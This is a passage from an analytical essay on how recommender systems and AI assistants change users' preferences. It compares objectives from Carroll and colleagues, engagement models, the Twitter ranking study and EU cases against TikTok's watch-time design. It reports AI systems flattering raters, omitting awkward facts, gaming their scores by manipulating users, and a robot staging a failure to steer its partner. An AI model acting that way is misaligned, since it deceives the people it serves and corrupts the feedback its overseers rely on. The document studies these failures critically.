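### Does preference satisfaction justify recommenders?

Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, argue that the usual defence of recommender systems is defective. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

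1. Researchers commonly describe recommenders as systems that estimate users' preferences and use the estimates to recommend good items.
2. This description also serves as a justification. It defends recommenders by their effects on people's welfare, and it takes satisfied preferences as the measure of welfare.
3. Such a defence needs a coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related, and research on recommenders doesn't have one.
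4. Most of this research therefore has no explicit theory of which preferences matter for welfare. It gestures towards old economic theories that decades of work in behavioural science and philosophy have contradicted.
5. That makes it doubtful whether recommenders have genuine information about welfare-relevant preferences at all.

In Lena's case, the company sees 90 minutes of viewing, infers that she prefers clips, and infers from this that her evenings are going well. The inversion problem makes the first inference uncertain, since she may watch because each clip starts automatically. The second can be wrong even if the first is right, because people sometimes want things that do them no good.

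A defender could reasonably reply that recommenders don't have to wait for a finished theory, since a film site that suggests films its users go on to enjoy does them some good on almost any account of welfare. Khosrowi and Beck direct their criticism at the justification, and they propose a research programme, drawing on several disciplines, to supply the missing theory. But a rough measure is much less useful when the system being measured can change it, as when the concert-goer's assistant raised its score from 25% to 100% without finding any more concerts.

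A better theory of the link between choice and welfare would also have to cover what to do when a person's welfare-relevant preferences change. Without that, the company could learn from the theory that Lena sincerely wanted to avoid clips in January and sincerely wants them in June, but not which preference should guide the assistant.

### Four possible judges

Four of the objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare score each step with the function R_θ from their formal model. They differ only in the subscript, which specifies whose outlook counts:

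| Whose verdict | Total that the system maximises, on average | Rationale |
|---|---|---|
| The initial self | Σ_t R_{θ_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) | If changes in preferences earn nothing, the system should have no reason to cause them. |
| The self at each moment | Σ_t R_{θ_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) | Whoever lives through a moment should judge it. |
| The final self | Σ_t R_{θ_H}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) | People refine their wants over time, so hindsight judges best. |
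| One privileged self | Σ_t R_{θ*}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) | If one outlook is correct, it should judge everything. |

Each sum runs over all H steps, from t = 0 to t = H − 1.

Derek, the reluctant poet adapted from Parfit, shows how much depends on which self does the scoring. He longs to be a poet, but dislikes the life once his assistant has encouraged him into it. Suppose the assistant works with him for three months. He doesn't write in the first month, whatever the assistant does. After a month of encouragement, he starts the next month as an unhappy poet. If the assistant stops encouraging him during that next month, he gives up poetry at the end of it and his old ambition returns. Ambitious Derek scores each month of writing at +10, and Derek the poet scores it at −10. Both score a month without writing at 0. The −10 comes from Carroll and colleagues, and the other numbers are invented.

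| Whose verdict | Assistant never encourages him | Encourages him for all three months | Encourages him for two months, then stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derek at the start | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Derek at each moment | 0 | −20 | −20 |
| Derek at the end | 0 | −20 | 20 |

The assistant should make Derek a poet if his initial self is the judge. The rationale for using that self fails here because the assistant earns points for making Derek a poet, which changes his preferences, even though it earns none for the change itself.

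Carroll and colleagues make the same point with a less dramatic example. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one less than he aims for. An assistant can best satisfy his initial preferences by making him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three units and so drinks two. His initial self scores this outcome at 0, up from −1. The anxious Charlie, still one unit short of his target, scores it at −5.

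The initial self is also whoever the person happened to be when the system learnt their preferences. If Bob, whom an assistant can turn into a conspiracy theorist, is already one then, the best policy by his initial preferences is to keep him one. If he returned to his old outlook, the system would convert him again. Asking him for fresh instructions every few months may not help, since a committed conspiracy theorist will probably ask for more conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues call this "lock-in". Lock-in can also prevent harmless changes. In the soup game, a robot that serves a plate-lover's initial wishes has an incentive to stop them from ever delivering an onion, even when the onion would help finish a soup, because they might start to enjoy delivering onions.

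Judging each month by Derek's outlook at the time avoids these results. It spares him the poet's life and lets people grow into new interests. But it also gives the soup robot its reason to block the plates, and it rewards the assistant for converting Bob if the assistant has at least three steps.

If the final self judges, the assistant does best by keeping Derek at his desk for two months and then letting him quit. He suffers through both months of writing, but the assistant has in effect selected its own judge, a later Derek who admires poets again and gives those months 20. Bob fares even worse under this standard, because a single conspiracy theory is enough to make converting him the higher-scoring choice. The original Bob's score of −100 for being converted doesn't count, and the converted Bob scores it at +100, whereas an unconverted Bob would have scored inaction at +10.

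Designers who privilege one self must still decide which one. If they privilege Derek's ambition, the assistant should encourage him, and if they privilege the poet's experience, it should leave him alone. Carroll and colleagues see nothing wrong with a privileged self that leads to good behaviour, but they doubt that anyone can find one for complicated settings. Some philosophers would appeal to an ideal observer, who is fully informed, impartial and calm. Roderick Firth thought that such an observer would have to be omniscient. Designers can't consult an omniscient Derek, so if they want an idealised judge, they have to settle for something closer to Derek after informed reflection. Even if the judge is correct, the person may not come to share its outlook. If drinking two units of water really is best for Charlie, frightening him still leaves him failing by his own standards.

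### Judges that training methods choose

Developers seldom choose a standpoint explicitly. Carroll and colleagues argue that common training methods nevertheless resemble particular ones.

Recommenders trained to maximise long-run engagement roughly follow the verdict of the user's self at each moment. A chatbot would do the same if users rated every reply and developers trained it to maximise the total rating over a conversation. If users instead rated the conversation once, at the end, only the final self's verdict would count.

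Developers usually train chat assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. The raters choose after reading the answers, so their choices reflect any effect the answers have had on their opinions. Carroll and colleagues therefore liken this to judging by the final self's preferences, though here the final self is only a minute or so older than the initial one. This would explain why such training can reward flattery, an authoritative tone or the omission of awkward facts.

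In this kind of training, the opinions that matter often come from paid raters, not users, so the model has a direct incentive to win over the raters. It may later flatter users because flattery worked in training, even though nobody rewarded it for changing what those users want.

If a system interviewed someone about their goals and then pursued those goals through months of conversations, it would come closer to serving the initial self. Methods that try to remove people's biases and infer what they "truly" want are closer to serving the privileged self.

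These comparisons depend on simplifying assumptions. For example, the system must be able to tell what state of mind each piece of feedback came from, and people in the same state of mind must change in the same ways. If the system can't tell, training blends the verdicts of many people in many moods into one set of scores. The privileged self is then one that nobody chose and that may not match any real person. Carroll and colleagues cite work showing that, under weaker assumptions, this kind of training combines different users' preferences in the same way as the Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option points according to its place in each voter's ranking. Few developers would say they had chosen to settle disagreements between a person's earlier and later selves this way.

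### Giving every self a veto

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, avoids choosing one judge. It allows a policy π only if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ

where EU_θ is the expected total score by outlook θ, π_noop is the policy of doing nothing, and Θ contains every outlook that the system could bring about. The idea comes from game theory, where a "participation constraint" ensures that nobody who joins a deal ends up worse off than if they had stayed out.

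The rule has an advantage over adding up scores because each self compares the policy only with doing nothing, so it doesn't matter if one self gives higher scores than another. An assistant can't satisfy the rule by making someone easier to please, because the earlier self, who was harder to please, can still veto the policy.

Under this rule, Derek's assistant must leave him alone, because both ways of encouraging him score −20 by the poet's outlook and inaction scores 0. That protects him from an unhappy life, but he also never gets to try what he wants most, because of objections from a later self who will now never exist.

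The rule often permits nothing, because it gives a veto even to versions of Lena that the assistant never brings about. A more capable assistant could lead her to more outlooks, each with its own veto, so if its options otherwise stay the same, the rule becomes stricter as the assistant gets better at changing people. Some caution about powerful systems makes sense, but this rule would also stop a skilled tutor from giving lessons that it would allow a clumsy tutor to give.

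Philosophers who write about nudges have proposed tests that rely on the judgments of fewer selves. A nudge is a change in how someone presents options, such as a new default, that leaves people free to choose. In a 2019 paper, L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein discussed nudges that change the chooser. The test Paul and Sunstein consider, as Carroll and colleagues report it, is whether people are better off after the nudge, as judged by themselves.

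Suppose every version of Lena would rate evenings without the assistant at 5. Her later verdicts on the four policies are 9, 6, 7 and 8, so all four pass the test. The test can't detect when a policy has itself caused people to approve of it. Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher who works on decisions that change people, objected in 2022 that the test can mislead for this reason. He proposed that people should judge a nudge beneficial both before and after it.

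On a simple reading of Pettigrew's test, Lena's January verdicts rule out policies A and D, as they did under ParetoUD. The news digest and the language lessons pass, since both get more than 5 before and after. The test doesn't rank them. In January Lena slightly prefers the digest, but the later verdict on the lessons is one point higher than the later verdict on the digest. The test may also be too strict about the choir. If people could change only in ways they approved of beforehand, many would not have the things they are now most grateful for.

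### Do past desires still count?

Pettigrew's test lets the earlier self block a change that the later self welcomes. That is hard to defend if a desire stops mattering once the person no longer has it.

Derek Parfit raised this problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in the passage that Carroll and colleagues adapted. He imagines a man who most wanted to be a poet when he was young but no longer wants to write. If fulfilling a desire matters equally no matter when the person has it, he has a strong reason to write poems now. Most people find this hard to believe. But if his past desires don't count because he no longer has them, someone could dismiss his future desires because he doesn't have them yet, and few people think it sensible to ignore what they will want next year.

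Parfit points out that some desires are conditional on their own persistence. Someone who plans to have fish for dinner usually wants it only if he still feels like fish in the evening. But the young man wanted to be a poet even if he later stopped caring about poetry.

The distinction helps interpret Lena's score of 2 for policy A. Perhaps in January she didn't feel like watching clips. That preference lapses when her tastes change, and it gives little reason to complain about June. Or perhaps she didn't want to become a person who spends every evening on clips. Then her earlier preference was already about June, and losing it is what she hoped to avoid. The score alone doesn't show which is true, but the assistant could ask her in January.

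Parfit also discusses the "present-aim theory", on which it is rational for people to act on what they want now, without giving special weight to what they will want later. Carroll and colleagues consider it broadly equivalent to using the initial self as judge, perhaps with the plan revised at each step. A person can apply the theory at any moment, since there is always something they want now. It is less useful to an assistant planning five months of Lena's evenings, because she may want different things at different points in those months. The assistant can't judge all those points from a timeless view either. On Carroll and colleagues' reading, Parfit rejected a timeless view of one's life as a practical possibility because people make every evaluation at a particular time.

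### Weighing Lena's selves

Pettigrew had proposed a different way to combine verdicts in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). A person facing a decision should take a weighted average of what their past, present and future selves value. He distinguishes a person's "local" utilities, which record what they value at one time, from the "global" utilities that result from the averaging and that should guide their choices. (His test for nudges uses the global utilities, so it is less simple than comparing two scores.)

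Lena's case needs only two of these selves. Let w be the weight on her verdict in January, E, and let 1 − w be the weight on her verdict after the policy has changed her, L. Each policy's score is then

S = wE + (1 − w)L

| Policy | E | L | S | w = 0.2 | w = 0.4 | w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: short clips | 2 | 9 | 9 − 7w | 7.6 | 6.2 | 4.8 |
| B: brief news digest | 7 | 6 | 6 + w | 6.2 | 6.4 | 6.6 |
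| C: language study | 6 | 7 | 7 − w | 6.8 | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| D: choir | 3 | 8 | 8 − 5w | 7.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 |

The clips and the language lessons tie when 9 − 7w = 7 − w, which gives w = 1/3. The lessons and the digest tie when 7 − w = 6 + w, which gives w = 1/2. So the assistant should show clips if Lena's January verdict gets less than a third of the weight, teach her Italian if it gets between a third and half, and offer the digest if it gets more than half.

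Language study wins at the middle weights because both verdicts on it are fairly high, even though neither column ranks it first. The choir doesn't win at any weight. January's Lena scores it only one point higher than clips, and the Lena who sings scores it one point lower than the Lena who loves clips scores clips. The calculation uses only her verdicts, so the choir gets no credit for doing the most for her well-being.

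These results assume that all the scores are on one scale, but even the later column contains verdicts from four different Lenas. If months of easy entertainment have made the clip-lover a more generous scorer, and her 9 expresses no more satisfaction than a 7 from any other Lena, policy A's score becomes 7 − 5w. Clips are then never the best option, and the choir, which was never best before, is best whenever January's verdict gets less than a quarter of the weight. A researcher could easily misjudge a single score by two points.

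Carroll and colleagues consider Pettigrew's theory significant progress but raise two doubts about the weights. First, if a person reassesses the weights at every decision, even reasonable weights could lead to inconsistent plans. Lena might start Italian in January because she cares about who she will be in June, then drop it in March because she has come to care more about tonight. Second, it may be impossible to separate the weights from the scores. When the original Bob gives −100 to being shown conspiracy theories, that score presumably already reflects how little he cares for the opinions of a happy conspiracy theorist. Similarly, if Lena's score of 2 for clips includes some contempt for the person she would become, giving that score a high weight counts the contempt twice.

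Pettigrew also wrote for people who are deciding about their own lives. They can set their own weights and live with the results. An assistant's makers would be setting the weights for someone else, and their product would have helped to create the later self whose verdict they weigh. They might reasonably give that verdict less weight if the assistant had produced it by covert pressure than if Lena had knowingly worked towards it. This would let them treat the clip-lover and the singer differently, but it relies on a judgement about the process that can't be derived from the average.

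Some philosophers doubt that any such calculation could be rational. Edna Ullmann-Margalit argued that a decision big enough to change who someone is also changes the standards they would judge it by, which leaves no fixed standard for choosing rationally. Five months of clips may not be a decision on that scale. Still, a company that gives Lena's January self a weight of 0.3 will show her clips, while one that gives it 0.35 will teach her Italian, and neither could point to anything in her preferences that makes its weight the right one.

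## Should steering aim at more time spent or at time saved?

The makers of Lena's assistant could avoid weighing her earlier verdicts against her later ones by choosing a target that doesn't depend on her verdicts. Time seems suitable because it can be measured the same way in January and in June, even if Lena's preferences change in between. But people who favor measuring time disagree about whether a good system takes up more of it or less.

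### Three ways to count minutes

At least three different targets use minutes:

- Time spent is how long a person uses the product, and more is better.
- Time needed is how long a person takes to reach a given result, such as a booked appointment, and less is better. This is the target of time efficiency.
- Unregretted time is the part of the time spent that the person doesn't later wish they had used differently, and more is better.

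A company can read time spent from its own logs, but to measure time needed, it has to know what each user was trying to do and whether they succeeded. Someone who closes a map after forty seconds may have found the restaurant or given up. To claim that the map saved them time, the company also has to estimate how long they would have taken without it, another baseline that nobody can observe. *Choices, Values, and Interfaces* (Fast, 2019) makes a similar point about YouTube. People may go there to learn something, to feel connected or to find inspiration, but watch time doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

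To measure unregretted time, a company has to ask users whether they regret the time they spent, because its logs don't record this. Platforms rarely have answers for more than a small share of what they show, and the answers may change depending on when users are asked.

### The case for time spent, and a model of how it fails

There are reasons besides convenience to aim at time spent. Lena can close an app whenever she likes, so if she stays for an hour, she seems to value it more than whatever else she could have done with that hour. Aiming at time spent also lets a platform serve tastes that its designers don't share or would never have thought to ask about.

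*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how this reasoning can fail even for a platform that cares only about its users' happiness. In the paper's model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The impulsive self reacts to one item at a time, such as a video. If the item appeals to it, the user automatically moves on to the next one. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to leave. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, taking into account how long the impulsive self is likely to keep going.

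The model uses four quantities:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self, as long as that self is still interested.
- W is the value of doing something else instead.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self is still interested.
- p is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan call this the content's "moreishness".

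A session has two phases. In the first, the reflective self wants to be there. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net benefit of v − W. In the second, the reflective self has had enough, but the user stays for as long as the impulsive self keeps reacting. That adds p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs W because the user could have been doing something else. The expected session length T and the expected benefit S are therefore

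T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If S would be negative, the user doesn't open the app, and both quantities are zero.

Suppose v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8. The reflective self then wants five items on average and gains five points from them. The table shows what happens as the content becomes more moreish and nothing else changes.

| p | Items the reflective self wants | Extra items | Session length | Benefit to the user |
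|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 5/6 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | – | – | 0 (stays away) | 0 |

A platform that measures only session length will raise p to 5/6, which doubles session length and eliminates the user's benefit. If it raises p any further, the user suddenly quits, even though engagement had been rising until then. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the platform can vary only moreishness, the setting that maximises engagement leaves the user with no benefit, for any starting values of v and q at which people would use the app.

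The platform could also have made sessions longer by improving its content. If p stays at zero and q rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the average session again has ten items, but the benefit is now ten points. The platform can't tell from session length alone which of these has happened.

Engagement can mislead even when the impulsive self plays no part. Raghavan (2022) gives the example of someone looking for a tutorial. A series of confusing videos would keep them watching longer than one clear video would, but help them less. With W = 1 subtracted for each video, one video worth 9 gives a benefit of 8, while five videos worth 2 each give a total benefit of 5 and five times the engagement.

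Platforms need not remove everything that appeals to impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues compare a platform to a party host who refills whichever bowl is emptying, which is a bad policy for potato chips but a good one for salad. Sometimes the content that makes people want more is also content they value more on reflection. Engagement and benefit then rise together up to a point, after which more engagement no longer means more benefit. To find that point, a platform needs evidence besides engagement, such as user surveys or a test of which kinds of content people stop watching when autoplay is off.

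As with the smart pantry, the impulsive self makes more of the decisions, so behaviour changes while preferences stay the same. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan distinguish moreishness from addiction partly because, in models of addiction, past consumption can also change how much someone benefits later.

Policy A does change what Lena wants, and this makes the failure harder to detect. Suppose p is 5/6 and five months of clips raise the value she finds in each one from 2 to 3. Her benefit rises from 0 to (3 − 1)/0.2 − 5 = 5, as much as she had before the clips were moreish at all. Judged by her preferences in June, the company has repaired the damage, although it did so by changing Lena rather than the clips. A company that maximised time spent could raise its score either by getting her to watch more than her reflective self wants or by changing what her reflective self wants. The model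 gives grounds for objecting only to the first.

### What Twitter's users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested how far engagement and stated preferences diverge on a real platform. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users of Twitter (now X). For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

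Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked timeline made people spend more time on the platform than the chronological one. But participants rated the ranked tweets only very slightly higher, by 0.06 standard deviations, and they rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological ones. The ranked tweets also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (by 0.24).

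These results suggest that time spent is weaker evidence of what people want, at least for politics. They don't show that most of Twitter's ranking went against users' wishes, since users slightly preferred its selection overall.

Milli and colleagues built a third timeline from the ten tweets that each person said they most wanted to see. It contained less anger and partisanship than Twitter's ranking, almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. On Facebook, Agan and colleagues found that ranking by stated preference reduced the bias towards people's own race or religion. The results may differ because people favour their own race or religion more by reflex but avoid political opponents deliberately.

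The third timeline was drawn from only about twenty tweets per person, half of which Twitter's algorithm had already selected. A platform with millions of tweets might find polite ones from the other side that users would welcome. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter's users overall. Because the study covered a single moment, it can't show whether months of ranked tweets change what people say they want. If they do, the gap between engagement and stated preference could shrink without the ranking improving.

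### Saving time on the road

Traffic planners have long tried to reduce lost time. In *The Green Choice*, Bıyık, Lazar and colleagues (2019) imagine a city with several parallel roads, where some people drive themselves and others order rides in self-driving cars. If everyone takes whichever road is fastest for them, congestion can make the average journey take much longer than it has to. The ride service tries to prevent this by charging different prices for different roads, so that some riders choose a slower but cheaper one.

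To set the prices, the planner first learns how each rider trades time against money. It asks riders to choose between options such as a fast expensive road, a slow cheap one and walking, and infers the trade-off from their answers. In the model, a rider's score for a road is

−ω₁ × travel time − ω₂ × price

where ω₁ and ω₂ are the weights that this rider gives to time and money. Riders usually, but not always, choose the option with the highest score.

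Suppose a rider thinks a minute is worth 50 cents. The fast road saves her ten minutes and costs four dollars more, so she will probably take it. If the planner raises the difference to six dollars, she will probably take the slow road. The price has changed her choice, but she still values a minute at 50 cents and would go back to the fast road if the price fell. Bıyık and colleagues assume that the weights riders give to time and money are fixed, so nothing in their model could count as shaping preferences.

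They asked 21 people in several countries to answer 40 such questions each, then set prices for five invented road networks, asked the same people to choose again, and calculated the traffic that would result. Compared with the best outcome in which every traveller selfishly picks the fastest road, prices cut the average delay from 4,194 seconds to 2,090 in one network and from 1,757 to 958 in another. In two others, they cut it by only about 4 to 5%. Delay also fell a lot in the fifth and shortest network, but far more people than expected chose to walk instead of paying. Because nobody actually drove, the study tests whether the planner can predict people's stated choices and leaves open whether it could reduce traffic on real roads.

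### A robot that leads its partner

In human–robot teamwork, the system can influence people more directly. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017) summarises several years of experiments in which a person and a robot share a task, such as carrying a table through a door or clearing away bottles. A robot can learn how its partner likes to work and adapt to that. In one experiment, people finished faster when the robot anticipated their preferences than when they had to specify its actions by hand, at least in complicated positions. The robot saved them time without changing how they wanted to do the job.

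Sometimes a robot has information that its partner lacks, and the partner's way of working is worse. The robot then estimates how willing the person is to adapt. In the bottle task, the person steers a robotic arm with a joystick and wants the left bottle first, but the robot's score is higher for the one on the right. The robot first moves straight ahead and watches what the person does. If they keep pushing left, it goes left to keep their trust. If they start to follow it, it leads them to the bottle on the right.

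On average, teams did better with a robot that used this method than with one that only followed, and people trusted the two robots about equally. A robot that always went for its own choice scored best by definition, but people trusted it less.

In these experiments, a strategy can be better without being faster. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017), participants first said which of two bottles they wanted, and the researchers then programmed the robot to treat the other as best. This stood in for cases where one bottle is heavier and should go first, or where the robot would drop one while reaching for the other. The bottles stood symmetrically on the table, so the other bottle was better only by the robot's score, and participants could see no advantage in it. The same method would work if the score were the time taken to finish, but its value to the person would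 then depend on whether they wanted to finish quickly.

People moved the joystick differently, so their choices changed, but the results don't establish that anyone's preferences did. They may still have preferred the left bottle and found it easier to go along with the robot, especially since the researchers had told them that it "has a mind of its own".

In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), what changes looks more like the person's beliefs. The person doesn't know at first that the robot can't see one of the bins. If they leave that bin where it is, the robot may push it and knock another bin off the table. After seeing this happen, the person has a reason to move the bin, though they wanted a clear table all along. One of the models Nikolaidis and colleagues describe does allow the person's reward function to change until it matches the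 robot's, and the robot may even fail on purpose to teach the person. But their example is a person discovering the best response to the robot's actions, so this may also be a change in belief. A partner who knew the failure was staged might think it a sensible lesson, or resent the deception.

### Why time saved is an attractive target

Time saved has three advantages over most other targets. The clearest is that observers can check it. Once they agree on a result, they can time two ways of reaching it and compare them, without inferring a state of mind from clicks.

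Time is also useful for almost anything a person might want to do. If the assistant finds Lena a dentist's appointment in two minutes instead of twenty, she has eighteen minutes for clips, Italian or sleep. In the two-selves model, each item she skips gives her back W, the value of whatever she would do instead, and the assistant's makers don't need to know what that activity is.

The third advantage is that time efficiency requires less of a view about how people should live. A company that steers people towards choirs has to claim that singing is good for them. It needs no such claim to help Lena find a dentist faster, and she can decide how to spend the rest of the evening. Saving time seems a modest aim for a system that will inevitably influence people a little.

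Saving time is a modest aim only if the assistant saves it on results that Lena has chosen. If the assistant also steers her towards results that take less time, it favours some of her possible evenings over others. An assistant rewarded for quick satisfaction could teach her to be content with headlines, much as the concert-goer's assistant made him content with recordings. To prevent this, the designers have to specify the result independently of the preferences that the assistant can change.

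### What has to stay fixed

If steering aims only to save time, without specifying a result to achieve, it scores best when the person doesn't use the app at all. Policy B takes ten minutes of Lena's evening, but deleting the app would take none. Bıyık and colleagues noticed a similar problem in traffic. If their planner had minimised only average delay, it would have charged prices so high that hardly anyone ordered a ride. They therefore gave it a second goal, keeping as many people on the road as possible, weighted by a number θ.

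Their simulation shows how much depends on θ. There were 0.4 human drivers per second and demand for another 1.2 self-driving rides per second:

| θ | Average delay in seconds | Cars per second on the road | Share of ride demand served |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 0.44 | 3% |
| 20 | 97 | 1.27 | 73% |
| 1,000,000 | 111 | 1.60 | almost 100% |

At the lowest setting, the roads are fastest, but 97% of the people who wanted a ride don't get one. The average delay covers only people on the road, so it leaves out the time the others spend walking. At the highest setting, nearly everyone rides and the average delay is 21 seconds longer. Travel times alone can't show which setting is better, because that depends on how much the journeys are worth to the people who would otherwise stay off the road.

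A similar difficulty arises with Lena's assistant. The digest may well be the quickest way for her to learn the day's main news, but it will never teach her to hold a conversation in Italian, and 45 minutes a day may be as fast as anyone can learn that. Time efficiency can be used to rank two ways of learning Italian, but not to decide whether Lena should learn Italian, sing or watch clips, so it is incomplete as a target for shaping what she wants.

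People also value spending time on some activities. Choir members would not benefit from singing twice as fast to finish rehearsal in half the time, and nobody gains from rushing a walk with a friend, or perhaps an evening with a novel. A defender of time efficiency can answer that in these cases the activity is itself the result. If Lena wants two hours of singing, the assistant should save her time on finding the sheet music and checking the timetable, not on the singing. This is a good answer, and it fits policy D, under which she spends 20 minutes on the app and the rest of the evening in the choir. But it requires someone to decide which parts of an activity a person values and which she would rather shorten. Practising a difficult passage could be either, and she may have to do it to find out.

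Measuring time saved can also miss differences in quality. If an assistant explains a blood test in one minute and the patient leaves reassured, the logs show a quick success, whether or not the patient understood the explanation. A system trained to shorten such conversations has an incentive to sound as if nothing more needs to be said. Designers can add a test of quality, for example by asking the patient a day later what the result meant, but each test makes the measure more like the surveys that time efficiency was supposed to avoid.

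Saving time for one person can delay another. Jamróz, Akman and colleagues (2024), in *Social impact of CAVs*, simulated 1,000 drivers who chose between two routes every day. After 200 days, the researchers replaced some of them with a centrally coordinated fleet of self-driving cars. When the fleet was small and minimised its own total travel time, its cars got faster and the remaining human drivers got slower. With a larger fleet, both groups could gain. A fleet that minimised everyone's average travel time could make the whole system more efficient but journeys less equal. Any goal of saving time therefore has to include whose time is to be saved, and a rider who pays for a faster trip may not know whom it delays.

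Given these objections, time efficiency is a useful aim only when people agree on the result, care little about the process and can check the quality. Booking a dentist meets all three conditions, but most of the choices about Lena's free evenings don't.

### What companies say they count

In August 2025, OpenAI rejected time spent as its measure of success. It wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares more about whether people leave "having done what you came for" than about time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked. OpenAI introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. It also acknowledged that an update earlier that year had made the model too agreeable, and said it was improving how it measures long-term usefulness, not just whether people liked an answer in the moment.

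OpenAI's statement describes something close to time efficiency, where the fixed result is what people came for. It doesn't explain how OpenAI determines what that is. The purpose is easy to identify when someone asks for a summary of their inbox, but hard when someone opens ChatGPT because they feel stuck, which is one of OpenAI's own examples.

OpenAI also looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that they find ChatGPT useful. Return visits are a kind of engagement, but they are better evidence of usefulness than session length if the two-selves model is right, because the reflective self then decides whether to open the app. They show only that the expected benefit isn't negative, though. In the numerical case above, the user keeps coming back when the benefit per visit has fallen from 5 to 2. Raghavan is more cautious, and suggests that returning may reflect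 a mixture of both selves. Return visits also don't show whether the product has changed what people want. If personal conversations shift people's preferences towards AI, as in Shi and colleagues' trial, those people may well return more often, which would make ChatGPT look more useful by this measure.

Elon Musk has described the goal of X as maximising "unregretted" user time. This goal excludes minutes that people wish they had back, but it can still reward a system for taking more of their time. Suppose that in January Lena would regret 60 of the 90 minutes she spent on clips and none of the 20 she spent on the choir. Clips would still score higher, with 30 unregretted minutes to the choir's 20. If each regretted minute were instead subtracted, clips would score 30 − 60 = −30 and the choir would still score 20.

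Changing the formula doesn't help if the system can change what Lena regrets. Suppose that by June she has come to love clips and regrets only 10 of the 90 minutes. Policy A now scores 80 if we count only unregretted minutes, or 70 if we also subtract the regretted ones, and beats everything else the assistant could offer under either formula. Measuring time was supposed to spare the designers from choosing between Lena's earlier and later preferences, but regret is her own judgment, so someone still has to decide when to ask her for it.

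### The European Union's case against watch time

European regulators have begun to use the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, to challenge time spent as a target. In February 2026, the European Commission announced preliminary findings that TikTok's design breaks this law. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that the Commission thinks constantly rewarding users with new videos can push them into "autopilot mode". This resembles the state in which the impulsive self makes decisions. TikTok called the findings false and said it would challenge them.

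The Commission reached similar preliminary conclusions about Facebook and Instagram in July. According to Eunews (2026), a Commission spokesperson said in September that the features at issue include infinite scrolling, autoplay and push notifications, and that neither Meta nor TikTok had yet offered enough to close the cases.

Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reports that in the most recent step, on 6 November 2026, the Commission told TikTok to change how its For You feed ranks videos. The Commission's preliminary finding is that the feed can draw people into long runs of similar videos about subjects such as sadness or body image, because it treats watching and liking as signs of interest. A Greek account, advertising.gr's *Προειδοποίηση της Κομισιόν προς το TikTok για τις επιπτώσεις του αλγορίθμου του*, reports that the proposed remedies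 are for TikTok to stop using watch time as a signal for recommendations, rely more on what users explicitly say they prefer, and make its controls easier to use. The Commission found that pressing "not interested" may not be enough to change the feed, because the algorithm gives watch time priority over that request.

TikTok rejects these findings too, and told Reuters that they distort how its platform works, according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*. The company can still respond before the Commission makes a final decision, and could be fined up to 6% of its annual worldwide turnover.

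Under the AI Act's ban on manipulation, a regulator would have to show that a technique had distorted people's decisions. The Commission's approach avoids this difficulty because the Commission can object to autoplay, or to the use of watch time, as a risk that the platform failed to assess and reduce. If a platform as large as TikTok ran policy A, the fact that Lena had come to love her clips would be a much weaker defence than under the AI Act.

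Replacing watch time with explicit preferences would probably bring the feed closer to what people say they want. Results from Twitter suggest it could also reduce anger, though perhaps by hiding posts from the other side. The change would help users less if the feed has already changed their stated preferences. For example, someone with an eating disorder who has watched hundreds of videos about weight loss may press "not interested" on everything else.

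## Should steering aim at preferences people endorse on reflection?

Someone who watches clips every night may love them and still wish they didn't. Counting minutes, even unregretted ones, doesn't settle whether that wish should guide the system. A designer who thinks the wish should count could aim at endorsed preferences, which are those people approve of having after informed reflection. For Lena, this favours the Italian lessons of policy C, which she rates 9 out of 10 after such reflection, compared with 7 for the choir, 6 for the news digest and 3 for the clips.

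This target is attractive because it lets a system change people while leaving them to judge the change. The designers don't have to claim that Italian is better than clips, only that Lena would think so on reflection. But it is hard to work out what she would think, particularly after the assistant has influenced her for months.

### Wanting to want something

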